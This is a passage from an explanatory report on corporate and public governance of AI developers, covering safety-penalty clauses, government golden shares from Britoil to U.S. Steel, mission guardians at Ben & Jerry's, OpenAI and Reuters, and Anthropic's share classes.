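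The panel looks independent, since neither the founders nor the investors appoint it, and it can act without waiting for a complaint. But it would be hard to staff, because many of the people able to judge a frontier model's safety tests work or used to work for a developer, or own shares in one. The panel would also need access to internal records and a budget that the company couldn't cut. Otherwise it would learn about a skipped test only if an employee told it.

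Under the usual sunset, the votes would disappear, and a safety failure would give control to the investors the arrangement was meant to keep out. Those investors would then have a reason to hope for a failure. Passing the votes to a trust removes that incentive. It also gives the trustees a stake in the panel's finding, so they must have no part in choosing the panel.

A penalty this large also creates problems. If the founders value their control at $10 billion and the panel would catch one skipped test in five, skipping a test has an expected cost of $2 billion, enough to deter most shortcuts. But once they have skipped one, they would gain by spending up to $2 billion to ensure that nobody found out. The panel might also hesitate to remove the heads of a huge company over one missing test. A 60-day period to withdraw the model and finish the work would make it easier for the panel to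 rule that there had been a breach, but it would also let the company release first and test later.

The clause would also need protection from repeal, because founders with 50.1% of the votes and a board that agreed with them could remove it as soon as the panel opened an inquiry. Requiring the other shareholders' consent would help, but only if they voted on that question alone. Minerva Analytics' *The Dual-Class Debate* (2025) describes how Wise, a money-transfer company, won approval for a later sunset by bundling it with unrelated proposals, as The Trade Desk had done.

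## What has happened when governments held golden shares?

The clause in that example needs a judge whom neither founders nor investors can dismiss. A government is an obvious candidate because it answers to people who own no part of the company. Since the 1980s, several governments have held golden shares, which let them veto specified decisions at companies they do not own or run. These cases show how such a veto works in practice, though almost none involve AI.

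### Britain's special shares

Margaret Thatcher's government sold many state-owned companies to private investors. For some of them, it kept a single special share. By December 1987 it held special shares in twelve companies, including British Telecom, British Gas, Rolls-Royce and the airport operator BAA, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament. Each company's articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter, set out the government's rights and how the share would end.

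Ministers kept golden shares for different reasons. In a letter in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive, one minister distinguished companies that Britain wanted to control permanently, for defense or strategy, from newly privatized ones that needed temporary protection from takeovers while they adjusted.

Britoil, a North Sea oil company based in Glasgow, tested the idea first. In 1982 Nigel Lawson, then the energy secretary, told Parliament that the special share would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government found unacceptable. BP bought most of Britoil's ordinary shares anyway, and by February 1988 it owned about 80% of them. The special share still gave the government the power to replace Britoil's entire board. Lawson, by then Chancellor, agreed not to use it as long as BP kept a set of promises, which Hansard (1988) records:

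- BP and Britoil would spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million in 1988.
- BP would manage its combined British oil exploration and production from Glasgow.
- The total number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen would not fall because of the takeover.
- The government and BP would agree on Britoil's chairman and on most of its non-executive directors.

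John Smith, speaking for the opposition, called this window dressing and reminded Lawson that another minister had promised safeguards for Britoil's independence. Lawson replied that he had promised only to deter unacceptable buyers, and that BP was acceptable. Alex Salmond, a Scottish nationalist, pointed out that the two companies had spent more on exploration in 1985 than BP was now promising. Lawson blamed the difference on the collapse in the oil price in 1986.

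The golden share did not keep Britoil independent, but it gave the government bargaining power with BP. BP would have had much less reason to make promises to a government that could not sack Britoil's board.

At Jaguar the government agreed, without bargaining, to let the company's takeover protection end early. The carmaker's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15% of its shares, and the special share let the government veto any change to that limit. Both were meant to protect the company in its "formative years" and were due to lapse on December 31, 1990 (Hansard, 1986). By the autumn of 1989, large carmakers including Ford and General Motors were interested. On October 31 Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, announced that he would consent to lifting the limit if 75% of the shareholders' votes supported it. Ford bought Jaguar for $2.38 billion, nearly twice its earlier market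 value (Honest John, *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion*, 1989).

Ridley explained in Hansard (1989) why he gave up the Jaguar share early. It had 14 months left, so a buyer could wait for it to expire, and he would then have no say at all. Meanwhile, he said, guesses about how he might use the share were distorting everyone's decisions. He added that the share had never covered where Jaguar built its cars or did its research, so it would be wrong to use it to extract promises on either. Bryan Gould, for the opposition, called the golden share a charade and asked what use it was if the minister gave it up as soon as it might matter. Ridley then read out a letter in which Gould had suggested ending the uncertainty early.

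A veto deters a buyer only if the buyer expects the government to use it. Suppose a buyer would gain *G* from a completed takeover, would lose *C* if the government blocked it, and thinks the chance of a block is *p*. Bidding pays when

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pC*, which means *p* < *G*/(*G* + *C*).

If a buyer would gain £500 million from a successful bid and lose £100 million from a vetoed one, it should bid unless the chance of a veto is above 83%. A minister who waives one golden share also lowers the chance of a veto at every other company that has one. Gould asked Ridley whether it was now "open season on all golden shares".

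Britoil and Jaguar stand out because buyers came forward. A golden share that deterred buyers would leave little evidence, so these two cases probably make golden shares look weaker than they were. Lawson credited Britoil's share with keeping the company independent for more than five years, but nobody can tell how many bids it prevented.

### The Belgian exception

European Union treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member countries, and a golden share that lets a minister block investors is such a restriction. The European Commission, which enforces the treaties, took several governments to court over such shares. On June 4, 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled against France and Portugal but upheld Belgium's scheme (European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002)).

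France had kept a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and investors needed the economics minister's permission to own more than a certain stake. The court objected that investors could not know on what grounds the minister would decide, Agence Europe reported. Portugal had limited foreign holdings in privatized companies and required government approval for large stakes.

Belgium held golden shares in two gas companies, Distrigaz and the pipeline owner SNTC. The energy minister could oppose the sale of the pipelines, their use as security for a loan or a change in their purpose. Two non-voting government representatives also sat on each board and could ask the minister to annul a decision that went against national energy policy.

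The court accepted that protecting energy supplies in a crisis was a legitimate aim. It then asked whether the scheme went further than that aim required. In European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002), these features saved it:

1. The companies did not need permission in advance. The government had to take the initiative and object.
2. Strict deadlines applied. The minister had 21 days after receiving notice to oppose a sale of pipelines. The government's representatives had four working days to challenge a board decision, and the minister then had eight to annul it. Otherwise it stood.
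3. The powers covered only strategic assets, such as the gas network, and specific management decisions about them.
4. The minister could step in only when the aims of energy policy were under threat, and had to give formal reasons.
5. The companies could ask a court to review the minister's decision.

The Commission had argued that Belgium could write precise rules for pipeline companies instead. The judges thought such rules might restrict the companies more than a right to object in particular situations would. They also doubted that long-term planning alone would let the government react quickly in a crisis.

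Belgium told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used these powers. The judgment is therefore good evidence about how to draft a limited veto, but it doesn't show whether one works. The court was also protecting investors' freedom to buy shares, rather than protecting the public from a company.

Few other schemes survived. *European Court of Justice Issues Judgments on “Golden Shares”* (Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, 2002) predicted that governments could go on shielding privatized companies only in very limited circumstances. Within weeks the Commission was examining ten more cases (Agence Europe, *Commission examines ten "Golden Share" cases*, 2002). In 2003 the court ruled against Spain and against Britain's share in BAA, which Britain had not tried to justify on public-interest grounds (Law Gazette, *Golden shares*). The Netherlands lost in 2006, and Germany in 2007 over a law that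 protected Volkswagen from takeover.

### The U.S. Steel share

The United States rarely used golden shares until 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan wanted to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January, but President Trump allowed it in June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The deal closed on June 18. The lawyers Cooley, Carone and Liu, in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, thought it was the first time an American foreign-investment review had required a buyer to grant the government a perpetual golden share.

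The share has no economic value, and its holder cannot sell it, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath. U.S. Steel's charter sets out the share's powers, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) quotes it at length. Newsio (2025) lists more of them, including the limits on pay. The company needs written consent for the following decisions, among others.

| Decision | When the veto ends |
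|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | June 18, 2027 |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 18, 2035 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 2030 |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | No date |
| Making a material acquisition of an American competitor of the company or its suppliers | No date |
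| Ignoring the government's recommendations on trade cases | No date |

The company also needs consent to reduce or delay $10.8 billion of promised investment, to move jobs overseas, or to let its average spot price fall more than 15% below a benchmark. The plant vetoes do not apply to temporary idling or to events outside the company's control.

The charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, for as long as he is president. Under any other president, the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to PublicSource. The share has no expiry date. David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers union, said Trump had assumed "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

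Trump's administration used the golden share in U.S. Steel within about three months of its creation, stopping the company from shutting down its Granite City plant in September 2025 (Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*). In November Trump wrote to the company that he held the share himself. He delegated the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, to U.S. Steel's board (Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

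The share has also affected negotiations without being formally used. In the summer of 2026, the United Steelworkers were bargaining over new contracts with U.S. Steel and its rival Cleveland-Cliffs. Because the government could already stop U.S. Steel from sending jobs abroad, the union did not have to win that protection, according to a labor law professor in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Other observers expected the company to be slower to agree to higher wages, since it could no longer freely change its investments if business got worse. The veto does not cover moving work to non-union plants within the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the sale.

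The U.S. Steel golden share is far broader than Belgium's scheme was. The company must get government consent before acting on a list of matters that includes ordinary business decisions such as pricing, and anything it does without that consent is void. The consent clause sets no standard for granting or refusing it. The British shares failed because ministers would not use them, but Trump's officials plainly would. Vetoing a plant closure is easy for a politician because the workers know who saved their jobs. A minister who blocked a dangerous AI model would struggle to show that the decision had prevented a disaster, while the developer's customers and investors would notice the delay at once.

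### China's one-percent stakes

China's golden shares include an equity stake, usually about 1% of the Chinese subsidiary that runs the online service. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar investor in a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company, got one of three board seats and a veto over some decisions about content.

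One director out of three can be outvoted by the other two, so the board seat alone gives little power. It probably matters more that the director represents a government that also licenses the company and can punish it in other ways. According to Techdirt, ByteDance's app TikTok has said that the arrangement applies only to the company behind Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and not to ByteDance as a whole or the international app. ByteDance also trains large AI models, so the arrangement is the closest thing yet to a government golden share in an AI developer.

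American politicians have treated golden shares as a reason to distrust a company. Months before the U.S. Steel deal, Senator Lindsey Graham promised a bill to remove companies with Chinese golden shares from American stock exchanges.

### A public veto over AI developers

Most American proposals for public ownership of AI companies have been about money. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund", according to the American Action Forum. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026)). Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that by July Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House at that point, according to PYMNTS's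 *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), although earlier press reports had described preliminary talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill comes closest to a veto. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call (2026)). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares and could vote them to block decisions it thought would hurt the American people, according to Columbia Gorge News. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also called for equal representation on each company's board. The bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call. In November some Democrats were considering their own version of government stakes, while others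 questioned how Trump had negotiated his (International Business Times' *Trump's Corporate Investments Find Unexpected Fans Among Democrats* (2026)).

Owning half the stock might not bring half the votes. If the fund held half of Anthropic's one-vote shares, it would have about 25% of the votes on most matters, because the co-founders' share carries 50.1% of the total. Altman's 5% would bring about 2.5%. Unless Congress overrode the company's charter, the commission could not block anything with its votes alone, and its influence would depend on the board seats. A golden share avoids this problem because its veto does not depend on how many votes the holder has.

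A golden share with no economic value also avoids a conflict of interest. Suppose blocking a model would cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by $100 billion. A government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion by blocking it, and one with a 50% stake would lose $50 billion. A government with only the golden share would lose nothing on its holding, although it might still lose some tax revenue. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) makes a similar argument using Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. Those stakes do not seem to have made the companies greener, and in the post's account, dependence on the companies has held back the government's action on climate. The post recommends pursuing public wealth and public control separately.

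The case for a public veto rests on accountability. Sanders objects to a handful of rich people deciding the future of AI, and no outside shareholder can remove Anthropic's co-founders from control. Voters can replace a president, the Senate can reject a nominee, and a court can overturn an unlawful decision. A government, unlike a founder or an investor, also has a duty to people who would be harmed but own no shares.

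Opponents doubt that a government would use the power for safety. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that officials would end up choosing which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, harming competition and free speech. It prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This objection applies more to ownership and central control than to a narrow veto, but Britoil shows how a government can use a narrow power to win wider concessions. Lawson traded his power over the board for promises about exploration, jobs and research. A government that could block the sale of an AI developer could trade its consent for access to the models, or for fewer limits on how the military may use them. The Pentagon has been fighting Anthropic over such limits.

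A veto modelled on Belgium's would make that harder. The developer would notify the government before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. The government would then have a fixed period to object, could do so only on a published ground such as a serious risk of mass casualties, and would have to give reasons that a court could review. Each safeguard has a drawback when applied to AI. Twenty-one days is enough to study a pipeline sale but perhaps not to test a frontier model. Written reasons might have to describe the dangerous capability. Judges would have to weigh technical evidence quickly, some of it secret.

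Such a veto could stop a release but would not let the government run the company, and its usefulness would depend on who was in office. A developer that accepted the veto under an administration it trusted would still be subject to it under the next one, and an administration that wanted faster releases could do as Ridley did and never object.

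## What happened when mission guardians could override investors?

A company that trusts neither its investors nor the government to protect its mission can appoint private individuals to do it. These mission guardians can overrule investors, who do not choose them and cannot easily replace them. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's got a board of such guardians in 2000, and OpenAI combined one with outside investors in 2019. Both arrangements ended in public crises. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, concluded that guardians can be "worse than useless" because they may hurt both investors and the mission. But the news agency Reuters and several large European companies have had guardians for decades with much less trouble.

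### A board its owner could not dismiss

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. When it sold shares to the public in 1984, they kept control through a dual-class structure that gave them extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. In 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the whole company, and the founders' votes could no longer protect its mission.

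To close the deal, Unilever agreed to leave some authority with an independent board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, one of them with the chief executive. Nine independent directors, who at first came from the company's old board, held the rest. They elected their own successors. Although Unilever owned every share, nobody could remove an independent director unless a majority of the nine asked for it.

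| Subject | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Choosing the chief executive, finances and daily operations | Unilever |
| Social mission | The board had primary responsibility, working with the chief executive |
| Licences and other uses of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board could block any it reasonably judged to damage the brand's "essential integrity" |
| Charitable giving | The board |
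| Everything else | Unilever |

The two sides listed eleven social priorities, including sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to a growth hormone used in dairy cows. They agreed that the mission could evolve if it stayed consistent with its history, and the company's articles described the mission as progressive but nonpartisan. All the staff reported to the chief executive, so the board could forbid actions but had no staff to carry out its decisions.

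This worked tolerably for about twenty years. The board said its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but kept these disputes private.

### The West Bank decision

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included the Israeli-occupied West Bank and other areas beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In about 2014, activists began pressing the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales there. In July 2020 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan how to end distribution in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so he could hardly stop selling in the settlements without also stopping in Israel.

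On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted the promise included and told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and New York's state fund sold $111 million of stock. Senators demanded a reversal, Zinger sued, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had been buying Unilever shares, urged its chief executive to end the boycott.

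Unilever overrode the board in June 2022 and settled with Zinger. The directors' attempt to end his licence helped make him an owner, because the settlement transferred to him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, including the Hebrew versions of the trademarks.

The dispute's cost to Unilever's investors is harder to estimate. Fried and Reiter report that the company, then worth about $150 billion, lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, as rising commodity prices squeezed its margins. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when Unilever also tried and failed to buy GSK's consumer health business. The states' sales came to almost $1 billion by Gioino's count, less than 1% of Unilever's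 value. The dispute was plainly expensive and embarrassing, but neither figure for the fall in value separates its effect from that of Unilever's other problems.

### How the owner got its power back

The board sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised, among other things, two payments of $2.5 million to human rights organizations that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It then refused her choices, and an arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and censoring the brand's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

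Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it. Greenfield had already left in protest in September 2025, after 47 years.

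Magnum alleges that Mittal put friends on the board and steered about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyers call this a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights, and she is suing for defamation.

In August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims brought by Ben & Jerry's independent board and part of an eighth (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). He ruled that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules. The guardians had the right to choose their successors, but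 they have struggled to get a court to enforce it.

Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it would replace the charitable foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026). The foundation, which used to receive about $5 million a year from the company, will suspend operations on December 31 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

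Ben & Jerry's ice cream is selling well. Magnum reported growth of more than 9% in the third quarter of 2026, and the brand has over $1 billion in revenue (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*). Jochanan Senf, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, still has breakfast with Cohen every six to eight weeks.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's guardians had much more legal power than the Ben & Jerry's board. They were the directors of a nonprofit and chose their own successors. From 2019 they also controlled the for-profit subsidiary that employed the staff and built the models. Their mission was to build artificial general intelligence that was safe and benefited all of humanity, and they apparently had no duty to make money for investors. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board.

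In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were insiders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist. The crisis lasted from a Friday to the following Wednesday.

- On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of this only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
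- Over the weekend Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. It refused and gave the interim job to Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.
- On November 20, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part in the dismissal.
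- On November 22 the board reinstated Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, and the other directors left. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

During the crisis, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". Directors of an ordinary company could hardly have said this, but OpenAI's were accountable to a mission rather than to shareholders.

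OpenAI's board had the same legal powers on the Wednesday it agreed to reinstate Sam Altman as on the Friday it fired him. It could have kept refusing to bring him back, but Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, and there would have been little point in controlling the company if they had all left.

### What the 2026 testimony added

In 2023 the public heard little more than the vague charge that Altman had not been candid, and many people thought the dispute was about how fast OpenAI should release products. Sworn evidence came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who claimed that the company had illegally betrayed its nonprofit origins.

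Murati said in a video deposition that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. Former directors also testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino.

Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she may have a motive to damage Altman, but she had signed the letter demanding his return. The jury found against Musk on May 18, but his claim was about OpenAI's nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

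The testimony makes the board look less reckless than it did at the time. A chief executive who misleads colleagues about a safety review is a serious problem for any board, especially one whose job is to guard safety. If the directors had good grounds, they failed mostly in how they acted, surprising their largest investor and giving their staff little reason to side with them. If employees had heard evidence like Murati's in November 2023, they might have been slower to sign the letter, though many also held valuable shares.

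### Guardians who do too much

Critics of guardians usually expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and employees who own shares will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but warn that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot dismiss guardians, and nobody can pay them according to how much they benefit humanity, because nobody can measure it. Fried and Reiter therefore call them "agents without principals". They call the resulting danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", the risk that guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

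People who control a company but own little of it are tempted by bad decisions because they bear little of the loss. Guardians who own nothing bear none of it, so even a small private satisfaction from taking a stand can matter more to them than any loss to investors. But owning nothing is also the reason to have guardians, since they lose no money by delaying a dangerous model, while a founder with 5% of the company might lose billions.

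Fried and Reiter argue that both companies suffered the double failure. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop selling ice cream in the West Bank, but sales there will now continue indefinitely. OpenAI's directors thought Altman was unsafe, but he got his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's most safety-minded researchers, later left to start rival companies. Gioino notes that neither gave their new company a guardian structure.

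Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a large majority of shareholders can remove the guardians, though they acknowledge that this weakens the guardians' ability to protect the public. They don't claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Fried discloses that he has worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

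### What two cases can prove

Fried and Reiter found three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could sharply conflict with profit. In two of them, investors had no power to remove the guardians, and both arrangements failed. The third, Anthropic, has had no comparable crisis. Two cases are too few to reliably estimate the risk of failure.

Ben & Jerry's guardians lasted about 21 years before a public crisis, and OpenAI's lasted more than four. If the risk is the same every year, two crises in about 25 combined years suggest a risk of roughly 8% a year. A new guardian board would then have about a 45% chance of getting through its first ten years without a crisis. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 11% to 91%, so the data are consistent with guardians being either dangerous or safe.

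Fried and Reiter's choice of which companies to count also matters. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because no outside investors share in the profits, and The Hershey Company and Novo Nordisk because their guardians' missions depend on profit. These distinctions are reasonable, but the mission agreed at Ben & Jerry's in 2000 was mostly about sustainability, farming and charity, and it coexisted with Unilever's profits for two decades. The conflict became severe only when the board applied the mission to a war-torn territory not mentioned in the original priorities.

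Fried and Reiter themselves argue that taking sides on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was inconsistent with the historical mission and hardly nonpartisan. If so, the directors replaced the mission they had agreed to protect with one of their own, and nobody settled whether they were entitled to do so until the damage was done. This supports having a narrow mission and a quick, independent way to resolve disputes about it as much as it supports letting investors dismiss the guardians.

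It is also doubtful that OpenAI's investors were harmed. They came very close to losing everything, but three months after the crisis employees were selling shares at nearly three times the company's 2023 valuation. Fried and Reiter write that guardians "endangered or harmed" investors, and only "endangered" clearly fits OpenAI.

Both sets of guardians failed to protect the mission because somebody else controlled what they needed. Unilever held the rights that it gave to Zinger, and OpenAI's employees could leave. The two cases could therefore be evidence that the guardians had too little power. More legal protection would not have helped at OpenAI, where the board already had all the legal power it needed. It might have helped at Ben & Jerry's, though at a further cost to Unilever.

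### The share that protects Reuters

Reuters, which Fried and Reiter don't discuss, also has guardians whose mission can cost investors money. When the news agency went public in 1984, it gave a single Founders Share to a company run by trustees. The trustees have no say over ordinary business. But if someone tries to take control without their approval, or to change the protections for the agency's principles, the share gives the trustees enough votes to outvote the other shareholders. The principles date from 1941 and commit Reuters to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. The agency's rules also barred any one holder from owning 15% or more of the shares.

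That limit became an obstacle in 2007, when the Canadian information company Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. The deal would give the Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, about 53% of the combined business. The trustees waived the limit for Woodbridge, which promised to support the principles, and the merger went through in 2008. The Founders Share still applies to Thomson Reuters.

The waiver resembles the British government's decision to lift Jaguar's takeover protection, since the trustees gave way to a buyer they liked. It also resembles the Britoil case, because the trustees got promises in return and kept their share. The ownership limit was only a means of protecting the journalism, and trustees who could never make an exception might have left Reuters a weaker company. Still, a single family now has a majority of the votes, which the limit was meant to prevent, and the protection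 the trustees provide now depends more on that family's goodwill.

### Foundations that own companies

Denmark and Germany have many companies whose guardians are also major owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about a quarter of the drug maker's shares and about three-quarters of its votes. Its purposes are to provide a stable basis for the company and to support medical research and other scientific, humanitarian and social work. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control rights, and a separate industrial trust holds 93% of the votes.

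*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. An earlier study by Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies.

These findings undermine the idea that a company decays once nobody can vote its controllers out. But foundation-owned companies last longer partly because nobody can buy them against the foundation's will, and takeovers are a common way for companies to disappear. Founders may also be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already healthy. Lower turnover among managers could mean patience or complacency. The researchers measured how long companies lasted and how much they earned, not how often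 a foundation gave up profit for the public.

Fried and Reiter think foundations offer little reassurance to investors in an AI developer. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's profits to pay for its research grants, and the trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, needs Hershey's profits to run a school. The Hershey trustees would breach their duty by letting the company sacrifice profit for other goals. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require its guardians to give up profit. This is a convincing reason not to apply the Danish record directly to AI, though it doesn't account for Reuters.

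### Why some guardians last

The guardians that lasted mostly had clearer jobs. Reuters' trustees have few decisions to make, and although outsiders can disagree about whether Reuters is biased, they know roughly what bias means. OpenAI's directors had to decide whether a chief executive was good for humanity. The job of Ben & Jerry's board fell between the two, because its list of priorities was specific, but the contract let the mission evolve and relied on the board to keep it consistent with the company's history.

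A large economic stake also encourages guardians to take the business seriously. After Novo Nordisk lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, its foundation used its votes in 2025 to replace the chair and several other directors. A stake is not essential, however, since the trustees at Reuters have no financial interest to protect. For an AI developer, a stake could also work against the mission, as it could for a government that owned shares. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has owned about 26% of its for-profit business since October 2025, so it would bear about a quarter of the lost profit if it blocked a profitable model.

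The pace of change in an industry explains less than it first seems to about whether guardian control lasts. Ben & Jerry's had its crisis even though ice cream changes slowly, while Reuters lived through the arrival of the internet. OpenAI was fragile because its most valuable asset was its staff, who could resign. Its board faced the loss of nine-tenths of them within days, whereas Novo Nordisk would keep its factories and patents if its scientists left for a rival.

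Public supervision has helped guardians stay in place, although it hasn't always helped them make good decisions. A public authority oversees Denmark's foundations, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. The attorneys general did not prevent OpenAI's 2023 crisis, but in 2025 they insisted that the nonprofit keep control when OpenAI wanted to end that control. Ben & Jerry's board had only a private contract with the company's owner, and the board is now trying to enforce what is left of that contract in court.

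State supervision of guardians can be expensive, as it was at Hershey, the chocolate company controlled by a school's trust. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell their controlling stake so that the school's money would no longer depend on one company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop them because he feared for the local community. The trustees gave up and kept the control they had wanted to sell. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimated that the plan to sell had raised Hershey's share price by more than 25% and that dropping it lowered the price by nearly 12%. They calculated that the intervention destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and left the school worse off.

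## How is control of Anthropic locked in?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors through a single share with no claim on profits, whereas Hershey's trustees and Novo Nordisk's foundation get their votes from large holdings of stock. A company belonging to Anthropic's co-founders holds another share with no claim on profits, which has enough votes to elect the other three directors, so public investors can't elect any.

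### Five kinds of share

The amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on November 2 sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors and the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
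| F (one share) | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. The Class F (founder) share decides that vote by itself, even if every Class A share is voted against it. The Class T (trust) share doesn't count in this vote. The trust and the co-founders can therefore elect every director between them, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

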